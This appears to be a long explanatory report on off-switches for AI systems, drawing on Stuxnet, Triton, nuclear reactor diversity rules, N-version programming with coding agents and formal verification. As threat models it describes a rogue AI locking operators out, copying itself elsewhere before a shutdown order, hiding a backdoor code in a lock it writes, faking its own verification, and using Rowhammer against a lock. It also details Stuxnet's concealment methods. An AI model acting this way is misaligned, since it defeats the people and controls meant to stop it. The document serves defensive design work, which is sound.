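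The bill partly addresses this. As Anadolu explains, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out the order itself. The response would have to be proportionate, and a court could review it. But the company's own switch could still attract attackers, especially if they could reach it over a network. A button that works only when someone in the building presses it would be much harder for them to misuse, and the same design is needed to keep the switch independent of the AI.

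The Examiner opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. This is a better argument for such a button than the sponsors give, because people could still cut the power at a breaker without the passwords that a shutdown command might require.

A legal standard could also create false confidence. Once a company has certified its switch, its directors might approve a riskier model, and regulators might ask fewer questions. If the switch then failed against the kind of system it was meant to stop, the law would have made things worse. Lieu's reply, in effect, is that the government has no clear authority or process today, so even an imperfect rule would be an improvement. That is persuasive if the rule includes realistic tests, but the worry about false confidence seems stronger if companies can certify a switch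 they have tried only on a cooperative model.

The remaining objection is that the AI may not stay in one place. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, rejects kill switches and argues for containment instead. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their analysis covers only agents that cannot do this quickly.

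Lieu's case for urgency rests on closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. Such a model has fewer places to escape to than one that anybody can download, and a leading model needs expensive hardware wherever it runs. But a one-terabyte model could be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, far less time than a court would need to issue an order. Staff who suspect that a model is trying to escape should therefore unplug the network cables by hand before opening the breakers.

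## Stuxnet and Triton, attacks through the computers that program industrial controllers

Unplugging the network cables keeps new commands away from a data centre's power equipment, but it does not undo changes already made to the equipment's controllers. An industrial controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, motors or breakers. It has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows computer, called an engineering workstation, and load it onto the controller. Whoever controls the workstation can therefore control the machinery, including the equipment meant to protect it. People have attacked protective equipment this way, without using AI, at an Iranian uranium plant and a Saudi petrochemical plant.

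### How Stuxnet hid

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. SecurityWeek attributes it to the US and Israel. The malware's apparent target was the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the attackers therefore infected contractors, who carried the malware in on laptops and USB sticks.

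On the workstation, Stuxnet altered Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the company's controllers. It replaced the file that passes code between the workstation and the controller. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counts 109 functions in the original file. The replacement passed 93 of them on unchanged, so the software seemed to work normally. It intercepted the other 16, including those that write code to the controller and read it back. Stuxnet could then add its own instructions to a controller and hide them when an engineer viewed the program.

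An engineer who suspected that a controller was infected would normally have checked it with the same computer that had infected it. But the extra code was easy to recognise when viewed from a clean computer, according to Symantec.

Stuxnet involved two different attacks, which popular accounts often merge. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates the earlier one to late 2007. That attack took over the plant's protection system, which isolates failing centrifuges and releases excess gas pressure. Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and any alarm software while it closed valves to raise the real pressure.

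The 2009 attack sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. It hid the changes by suspending the controller's normal program, rather than by replaying earlier readings. The suspended program stopped updating the speeds in memory, so any screen showing them would have kept displaying the last normal values. Langner thinks staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

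### One tool behind two layers

The centrifuge drives and the protection system at Natanz had separate controllers of different models, so a wiring diagram would have shown two layers of defence. But Siemens made both models, and engineers programmed both with the same software, which was a coupling factor in Rausand's terms.

During the speed attack, the attackers left the protection system alone, although Langner says they could have disabled it with a very small piece of the code they had already written for the pressure attack. He infers that they wanted centrifuges to wear out in ways that baffled the engineers, rather than to destroy the whole plant at once. The protection system could still isolate broken centrifuges in 2009 only because the attackers had chosen not to disable it.

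Fast16, a still older tool, falsified engineering work before it reached any controller by silently changing the results of simulations. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine could get the same wrong answer. Fast16 dates from around 2005, though researchers first described it publicly in April 2026. It is almost certainly the work of a state, according to Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026). Symantec's *Fast16* adds that an expert might still have noticed inconsistencies in the results, and describes signs that users had gone back to an older version of the simulation software, which the attackers then targeted too.

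### How much damage Stuxnet did

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which draws on the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 1,804 of them, which made up 11 of the 18 groups in one part of the plant. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, probably because they had broken.

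The inspectors' reports give numbers but no causes. According to officials close to the agency, up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year without any sabotage. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose about 870 in a normal year. Losing 1,000 in a few months is far more than usual, but a batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain it. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of motor drive that Stuxnet looked for. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that malicious software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

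The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even less certain. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell below 4,000 around the start of 2010 and recovered to about 6,000 within roughly a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011). Yet uranium production rose during the months when the number of centrifuges fell. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Iran. Langner estimates a two-year setback but says the actual outcome is unclear because no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

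There is much less doubt about the concealment, because researchers have the code and can watch it run.

### Triton and the key

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that detects dangerous conditions in a plant. For example, if the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the system sounds an alarm and makes the process safe or shuts it down. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that such systems are supposed to run independently of a plant's other equipment. Nozomi Networks' *TRITON* describes them as the last automated defence against a catastrophe.

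In August 2017 attackers reached the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers, according to an E&E News story reproduced in knak.jp's *PetroRabigh へのmalware TRITON による攻撃*. From the workstation, they used the malware now called Triton to try to reprogram the controllers.

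A physical key should have stopped the attackers. Each controller accepts changes only after somebody turns its key switch to "Program", and Triton could deliver its payload only in that position, according to Schneider's advisory, quoted in Infosec Institute's *Triton Malware Hits Critical Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia*. The podcast Darknet Diaries says that staff had left six controllers in "Program" out of laziness. The controllers were ten minutes' walk from the control room, so an engineer working alone would have to make two round trips, one to unlock the controller before the change and one to lock it afterwards, a total of 40 minutes' walking. At one change a week, leaving the switches in "Program" would save about 35 hours a year.

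The plant shut down safely because the attackers apparently made a mistake. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that the processors' program code had failed a validation check, and the controllers stopped the process in response. E&E News reports that the control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. That fits better with controllers reacting to their own corrupted code than with the article's description of the shutdown as a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and explosion.

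The three processors exposed a change that had gone wrong, but they would probably have accepted a harmful program that loaded correctly on all three.

FireEye later said with "high confidence" that a Russian government laboratory in Moscow had supported the attack, according to ITPro's *FireEye accuses Russia of hacking Saudi chemical plant*. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that FireEye also found the same group inside another critical facility.

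### When an AI writes the program

Like the compromised workstation, an AI system that writes a controller's program determines what the controller will do. Suppose a data-centre owner asks an AI to program the controller that cuts power to a hall of servers when someone presses an emergency button. To prevent electrical noise from tripping the breakers, the AI makes the program ignore any signal shorter than two seconds. If a technician presses the button for only half a second, the power stays on. If the AI also wrote the acceptance test, and the test holds the button down for three seconds, the controller passes. If the AI filters signals the same way when it programs an alarm controller, that controller could ignore a brief but genuine warning.

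This case is much less sinister than Stuxnet. The people behind Stuxnet and Triton broke in from outside and had to stay hidden. An owner chooses to use an AI tool, can record everything it does and can read the code it produces, and the tool usually has no hostile aim. The two-second filter is visible in the code, so a competent reviewer could question it. If the filter is an honest mistake, nothing falsifies the operators' screens to hide it.

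But an AI tool used to program controllers has advantages that the attackers lacked, because engineers give it the plant's drawings and permission to change the program. Langner argues that Stuxnet's creators needed detailed intelligence about Natanz and a working test plant with real uranium gas. The key switch doesn't protect against the tool's mistakes either, because an engineer will turn the key to load its work.

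Stuxnet's method of hiding becomes relevant if an AI agent runs the workstation. The agent might write the program, load it, read it back and report that the two versions match. The last two steps are not an independent check because all four depend on the agent, just as engineers depend on a compiler that could add instructions absent from the source code. A person could instead read the program back on a clean computer that the agent has never used and compare it with the version that reviewers approved. This would reveal a hidden change but not the two-second filter, which would be in both versions, so somebody still has to review the program and test the button.

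### What safety engineers changed

The advice after Triton was mainly about restricting access. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* reports that Schneider told customers not to leave a controller's key in "Program" when they were not configuring it. (The headline reflects an early suspicion. FireEye later traced the attack to Moscow.) According to Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware is Bold and Important*, FireEye and Nozomi recommended putting safety systems on their own network and not connecting the systems' engineering workstations to any other.

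FireEye also recommended one-way links for programs that need data from the safety system. Such a link typically has a light source at the safety system's end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other end, so the safety system can send readings but cannot receive commands through the link. It is unclear how many plants have followed all this advice.

Langner warned in 2013 that relying on air gaps, antivirus software and security patches showed a misunderstanding of Stuxnet. He has a point, since Natanz was cut off from the internet and contractors' laptops crossed the gap anyway. Separation is still worth having because it forces an attacker to find such a route, when attacks over a network are becoming cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an OpenAI model had taken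 over a hardened test network in every completed run at a median cost of $168, though the model had its safeguards off, faced no human defenders and got a head start from a set-up error.

These measures do more against intruders than against flaws in a program that the owner has asked an AI to write.

| Measure | Against an intruder | Against a flaw in an AI-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Separate workstation | Blocks remote access, but not an infected laptop or USB stick | No help once someone copies the program across |
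| Key switch | Blocks changes while the key is in the locked position | No help, because an engineer unlocks the controller to load the program |
| One-way link | Blocks commands sent back along the link | No help with the original program, but stops an AI that reads the data from changing it by that route |
| Comparison on a clean computer | Reveals code that the workstation hides | Reveals later changes, but not a flaw in the approved version |
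| Hard-wired trip with its own sensor | Works whatever program the controller runs | Works if people set its limit without relying on the AI |

A key switch also protects best when it physically disconnects the programming circuit. If the controller's firmware only checks the key's position before accepting a change, altered firmware could skip that check. An owner can find out which kind of switch a controller has by asking the manufacturer for the circuit diagram. The owner can also add a control-room lamp, wired directly to the switch, that stays lit while the key is in "Program".

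A hard-wired trip goes further because it uses no program at all. Some nuclear reactors have backup systems of this kind. In the data centre, an emergency button wired directly to the breakers works the same way. The controller can still record the press and shut the servers down in an orderly way, but a half-second press would cut the power even if the program did not respond.

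## Backup systems in nuclear reactors and the test of independently written programs

Nuclear regulators were asking whether a reactor's backup was independent of its main protection system long before anyone used AI to design either. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor makers to examine their designs for failures that could disable several protection channels at once. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), now has detailed rules for deciding when two safeguards count as independent.

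### How the NRC counts safeguards

NRC reviewers judge digital protection systems by *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which assumes that any such system may contain an undiscovered design mistake shared by every identical copy. Its definition of software includes firmware and logic written in a hardware description language, so Petrie's security blocks would count as software even though they are circuits.

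An applicant who wants to install a digital system in a reactor must carry out a defence-in-depth and diversity assessment.

1. Rank the system by how much safety depends on it. The system that shuts down the reactor needs a more rigorous assessment than the control room's air conditioning.
2. List everything the system shares with other equipment, such as networks, power supplies and displays.
3. Suppose that a hidden mistake disables every copy of the system at once, and work out what would happen in each accident that the plant's safety report covers.
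4. Show that testing or diversity rules the mistake out, that different equipment would do the job, or that the consequences or the added risk would be acceptable.
5. Provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that the same mistake is unlikely to disable.

The third step doesn't require anyone to find the mistake or estimate its probability. This is useful because, according to the NRC, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are. An AI company could do the same by assuming that everything its model wrote fails at once, then listing what would still stop the model.

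To rule out a mistake by testing, the NRC requires tests that cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A relay with two on-off inputs has only four combinations, so an engineer can test it in minutes. A licence check with a 128-bit nonce has more than 10^38 possible nonces, too many for simulation to cover.

An applicant who relies on diversity to rule out a mistake must show that the different parts do not depend on common components. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could disable the safety function, or "engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both". Natanz would have failed this test, because engineers programmed the centrifuge drives and the protection system with the same Siemens software. An AI model that writes the code for two safeguards also seems to be a shared engineering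 tool.

The National Academies list the kinds of difference that the NRC recognised in its 1996 guidelines. The table applies them to an off-switch for AI.

| What differs | Example for an AI off-switch | If one AI model writes the code for both |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | One licence check in C, another in Rust | Both can misread the rule in the same way |
| Hardware | A lock in the chip, another in the server | Both can contain the same mistake in logic |
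| Design, including the design team | Two companies each design a lock | The teams are separate in name only |
| Signal | The chip's own power reading and a separate meter | Little harm, if the meter trips a switch without software |
| Function | Stop the chip computing, or cut its power | Little harm, if a person can cut the power by hand |

The 1996 guidelines also accepted what the Academies call "nameplate" diversity, in which two systems do the same job but come from different vendors. The current guide instead requires a documented reason to think the backup is unlikely to suffer the same failure.

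### When a reactor may do without a different backup

The NRC has recently given applicants more ways to meet its policy. Under the 1993 policy, quoted in NRC slides, applicants had to analyse each assumed failure for each event in the plant's accident analysis. In August 2022 the staff asked the commissioners to allow "risk-informed approaches", which consider how much a failure would add to the plant's overall risk. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, made clear that this could mean having no automatic backup that differs from the main system.

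The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the proposal that November and called it reasonable. The commissioners approved it with edits on 25 May 2023 (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*), and the new guide for reviewers followed a year later.

The applicant must still provide a different backup if the shared failure would significantly increase the risk and they cannot show that other measures are adequate. The manual controls do not have to be hard-wired, but they must still be independent of the digital system unless the applicant proposes something equally safe.

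This flexibility makes sense for reactors, whose operators have decades of records and detailed models of the whole plant. Nobody has comparable records for off-switches on AI. A hostile AI model might also time a failure to do the most harm, which a design mistake in a reactor can't do. A regulator of AI would do better to assume that a shared failure will happen and require a backup that works differently, at least until there is enough evidence to estimate the risk.

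Even nuclear engineers have no agreed measure of how much diversity is enough. The NRC warns its reviewers not to rely solely on a published scoring method, because nobody has benchmarked it. An IAEA report on backup systems finds that countries have not agreed on an adequate level of diversity or on whether to use analogue or programmable equipment.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on England's east coast, has a backup safety system that works differently from its primary one. In June 1989 a member of parliament asked about the wisdom of depending "solely" on computers for the reactor's safety. The minister replied that it would not, because a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a secondary system would work without computers (Hansard, 1989). According to a later answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the secondary system used established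 British technology, and inspectors would not let the operator load fuel until they had assessed its safety case.

Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* shows that the primary system has four parallel channels, called guardlines, which feed a vote. The secondary system is separate from all four.

Four channels protect very well against worn-out parts but, like identical security blocks in a chip, not against a mistake they all share. The engineers who assessed the reactor accounted for this by assigning a rate to common-mode failures. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that both systems met their reliability targets. The rate assigned to common-mode failures, rather than the rate of random ones, limited the reliability the engineers could claim.

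The primary software also received unusual scrutiny. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how the finished code was examined without running it. The paper also cites work to show that the plant's memory chips contained what the source code specified, which is similar to reading a controller's program back on a clean computer. The secondary system was still necessary because careful checking makes a mistake less likely but does not provide another way to shut down the reactor.

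The UK regulator, ONR, has since assessed a newer reactor design with a similar arrangement. The company had found significant shortfalls in how the design's main computer platform was produced. ONR accepted a programme of work to correct them, and judged that a hardware-based secondary system made the layers of protection different enough from each other.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

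A non-computerised backup is expensive, so engineers tried to get diversity from software alone. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two out of three versions will rarely be wrong on the same input.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write programs from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given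 size, and produced 241 yes-or-no results.

Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each completed a version. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out a common mistake. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. A version failed on an input if even one of its 241 results was wrong.

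Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that this would have happened on only about 127 inputs if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made them differ in borderline cases. Other students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another,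 and the first program failed whenever the second did.

Voting still reduced failures. A typical version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a typical group of three failed on about 40. The versions' separate failure rates imply that a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

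### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The programming was casual and the versions were poor | They were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments that reported failure rates |
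| 200 tests were too few | The students had already done their own testing; the 200 only checked that a version was fit for the experiment |
| A six-page specification left little room for diversity | It was short because it left the method to the programmers; the critics' 64 pages prescribed algorithms |
| The programmers were not properly isolated | About 3,000 miles separated the two universities, and every correlated failure involved both |
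| The programmers were students | So were the critics'; one participant with over ten years' professional experience shared failures with a student who had none |

The critics also said their own later study had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the study had not tested whether failures were independent.

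The best answer to the critics came from a separate experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. His group included one of the critics, John Kelly, and it also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The results appeared in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. They warned against relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, not against using it at all. US aviation authorities allow critical systems no more than about one failure in a billion hours, and a single copy would need to run for over 100,000 years to reach that many hours. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can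 justify assuming independence at that level.

### The experiment repeated with AI

The main obstacle to the method used to be the cost of having several teams write the same program, but AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents from five families, running 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. In 48 of the 69 attempts, the program passed the 200 acceptance tests and was then run on a million random inputs.

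Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. One very poor program inflates the expected figure, which makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. The programs in Pascal, the language the students used, had 419 shared failures, when fewer than three would be expected.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agents. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests would seldom catch it.

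Using different agents to write the programs helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

Ron and colleagues are still enthusiastic about voting because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad program, but not against a mistake that most of the programs in a group share.

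Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, which asked for a plain solution, for step-by-step reasoning, or for something unconventional. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and had the rest vote in groups of three. For each kind of group, they measured the improvement from voting as a share of what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

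| What varied in a group of three | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models therefore helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. Even mixed groups achieved less than half of the benefit that independence would have given, and groups of five did no better, although the best pairing, one model from OpenAI and one from Google, achieved 59% of it. No combination beat the best single model, which scored 0.98 for reliability on its own and 0.97 when paired with its strongest partner.

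The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are also where an attacker would look for a way past a lock. Counting shared failures can also understate how often programs share a flaw. On one task, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw.

Neither experiment used the strongest current models, and a contest problem is much simpler than a server's firmware. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but Goel and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. It is therefore unclear whether models' failures will overlap more or less as the models improve.

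### Two suppliers or two physical principles

A data-centre owner might buy a model from one AI company and have another company's model write the code for the first model's off-switch. This helps against sabotage but much less against accidental mistakes. The second model could make the same mistake as the first, such as writing a lock that accepts used licences, just as agents from different companies drew the wrong circle.

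The owner would gain more from a backup that works on a different physical principle. US rules require reactors to have two independent ways to control the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles. One must use control rods, and the other is often boron dissolved in the cooling water. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a licence check in the chip and a breaker that a person can open by hand. The breaker does not depend on licences, so a misunderstanding about used licences cannot affect it.

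Suppose that the licence check fails once in 100 emergencies. A second check from another supplier is equally reliable but shares a third of the first one's failures, so both fail together about once in 300 emergencies. A hand-operated breaker fails twice as often as the second check, once in 50 emergencies, but for unrelated reasons, so the licence check and the breaker fail together only once in 5,000 emergencies. The one-third is an assumption, but the breaker would still be the better backup if the two checks shared only 3% of their failures.

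The advantage disappears if one AI agent decides both when to refuse a licence and when to tell staff to open the breaker, so the breaker needs its own alarm. NRC reviewers also look for manual controls connected downstream of any equipment the shared failure could affect, such as an emergency button wired directly to the breakers.

A breaker also can't replace the licence check for chips that smugglers have moved to another country, where only the lock inside each chip could still stop the chips from working. For those chips, a second lock from an unrelated designer may be the best backup available, despite its limits.

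### What diversity costs

Knight and Leveson noted that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable, because there are more components to fail. The designer also has to decide what happens when two safeguards disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. That was acceptable because the crew could land without the system. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

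Stopping is usually the safe choice for an AI system too, but it means more false trips. Suppose that each safeguard misses one real emergency in 100 and trips falsely once a year, and that all failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Misses a real emergency | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | Once in 100 | 1 a year |
| Either of two can stop the system | Once in 10,000 | 2 a year |
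| Both of two must agree | Once in 50 | Almost none |
| Any two of three must agree | Once in about 3,400 | Almost none |

Requiring two safeguards to agree prevents nearly all the false trips, but it makes missed emergencies twice as common as with a single safeguard. Using three keeps both problems rare, but only if the owner can find three designs with little in common. An owner who cannot should probably accept two false trips a year, although staff may tire of them and disable one of the safeguards.

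A false trip can also be partial. The NRC warns that when a safety system has only partly started but indicates success, operators may take longer to sort out the problem than if it had not started at all. In a data centre, half the racks might lose power while the screen showed all of them as off. Staff would need a separate power reading for each row to notice.

Using different kinds of safeguard makes maintenance harder, because each needs its own spare parts, instructions and regular tests. Training one crew to maintain both the breaker and the licence check saves money, but it lets one misunderstanding affect both. The same is true of having one AI assistant write the maintenance instructions for both. At a minimum, different people should test the two safeguards, using instructions that did not come from the same model.

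## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written code and circuits

Choosing different suppliers and testers is hard because an owner seldom knows what two AI models have in common. Formal verification might remove the need to know this. Someone states precisely what a component must do, and a person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that the component does it. A trusted checker, a program small enough for people to examine fully, then accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker is sound, it does not matter who made the component or wrote the proof.

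Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates when writing proofs, because the proof checker will reject invalid ones and make it try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a machine-checked proof than handwritten code. This argument is the strongest reply to the worry about hidden dependence. If it holds completely, even the model being constrained could safely design its own safeguards.

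### A lock that opens only for a valid code

Imagine a lock with a keypad and a reset button. At each step, the user enters a four-digit code or presses reset, and a program responds.

1. When the power comes on, the lock is shut.
2. The valid code opens the lock.
3. Reset shuts it.
4. Any other code changes nothing.

The specification is one sentence: if the lock is open, someone has entered the valid code since the last reset or power-on.

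The proof shows that this sentence is true at the start and that no step can make it false. At power-on the lock is shut, so the sentence is true. Entering the valid code opens the lock but also meets the condition for the lock to be open. A reset shuts the lock. A wrong code changes neither the lock nor the record of earlier codes, so it cannot make the sentence false. These are the only kinds of step, so the sentence stays true however many steps the user takes.

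The checker confirms that each case follows from the program's rules, which is much easier than finding the proof. Testing every sequence of just ten codes would take 10^40 tests.

Suppose an AI writes the program and secretly makes the code 7391 open the lock too. The program violates the specification, because 7391 opens the lock after a reset even when nobody has entered the valid code. No valid proof can show that the program meets the specification, so a sound checker will reject any proof the AI submits. This works without anyone guessing the secret code, so making the code sixteen bytes long would not help the AI, although it would help against random testing.

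The specification still allows some bad locks. A lock that never opens satisfies it, and so does one that stays open for a year after a single valid code. Customers would soon complain if an off-switch for AI chips had the first fault, but they might welcome the second.

### What Claude proved

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, the small central part of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. At that rate, verifying a 3,000-line licence check would take about seven person-years.

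In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times as many as seL4 needed.

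The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude's proofs cover 239 of the points where these tests enter a library. They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

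According to EconoTimes, the guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. It does not cover faults that appear only when two threads interfere with each other, and the libraries may have other kinds of bugs.

Some programs failed because they had bugs, so Claude fixed them before proving the repaired versions correct. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ordinary tests had missed such bugs for years.

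Claude's proofs establish much less about each program than seL4's proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. A proof that a lock's software never crashes would not rule out a lock that opens for everybody. But the October method also covers assertions, which are conditions in the code that stop the program if they are false. A person would need to write only one line, asserting that the lock is open only after a valid code, and Claude could try to prove that the assertion never fails.

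Reports differ on who wrote the specifications in October. EconoTimes credits Anthropic with turning the fuzz tests into formal properties, while RBC-Ukraine credits Claude. The tests already existed, so Claude did not choose the standard it had to meet. A newly invented lock would have no such tests to start from.

Anthropic is publishing many of the proofs and has invited others to verify them. Anyone who distrusts the company can run the checker on their own computer, but they could not verify an auditor's opinion this way.

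### Provably compliant hardware

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed limiting AI in this way in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want "provably compliant hardware", meaning devices with a proof that they meet a written specification. AI would do most of the work of designing the devices and finding the proofs. People would decide what the specification requires and rely on a simple checker to enforce it.

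Their central argument is that even the most intelligent system cannot do something mathematically impossible, so a proved barrier should hold even against an AI far more capable than the people who built it. David Dalrymple, who had the original idea for flexHEG, later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with them and others. The paper divides the wider programme into a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

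In 2023 an obvious objection was that the proofs were impractical to produce. The October results largely resolve this for small programs, and chip makers already use formal methods on arithmetic circuits. The harder objections concern whether the proofs establish what people need.

### Memory that changes by itself

A proof about a device is a proof about a mathematical model of it. In the lock's model, the stored value "open" changes only when the program changes it, but in real memory a stored value can change without the program changing it.

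Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This fault is called Rowhammer. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, produced it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, with as few as 139,000 accesses.

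An attacker could therefore try to open the lock by running a program that hammers the row next to the bit for "open". Even if the lock opened, the proof would still be valid, because every step follows from the model.

The designers could respond by extending the model. For example, they could store "open" as a 64-bit pattern that differs from "shut" in every bit, treat any other pattern as shut, and prove that the lock stays shut unless all 64 bits flip. But they can only model physical effects they know about. The seL4 proof dates from 2009, five years before Kim and colleagues published their Rowhammer results, so it could hardly have accounted for the effect.

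Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is weaker when the adversary is a very capable AI, which cannot refute a theorem but might find a way to make the hardware behave differently from the proof's model of it. Ordinary software can trigger Rowhammer, so a constrained AI that runs its own code on a server could attack a lock that shares the server's memory. Giving the lock separate memory that the AI's programs cannot reach would prevent this attack without any new mathematics, but it would not stop someone with physical access from abruptly changing the lock's voltage.

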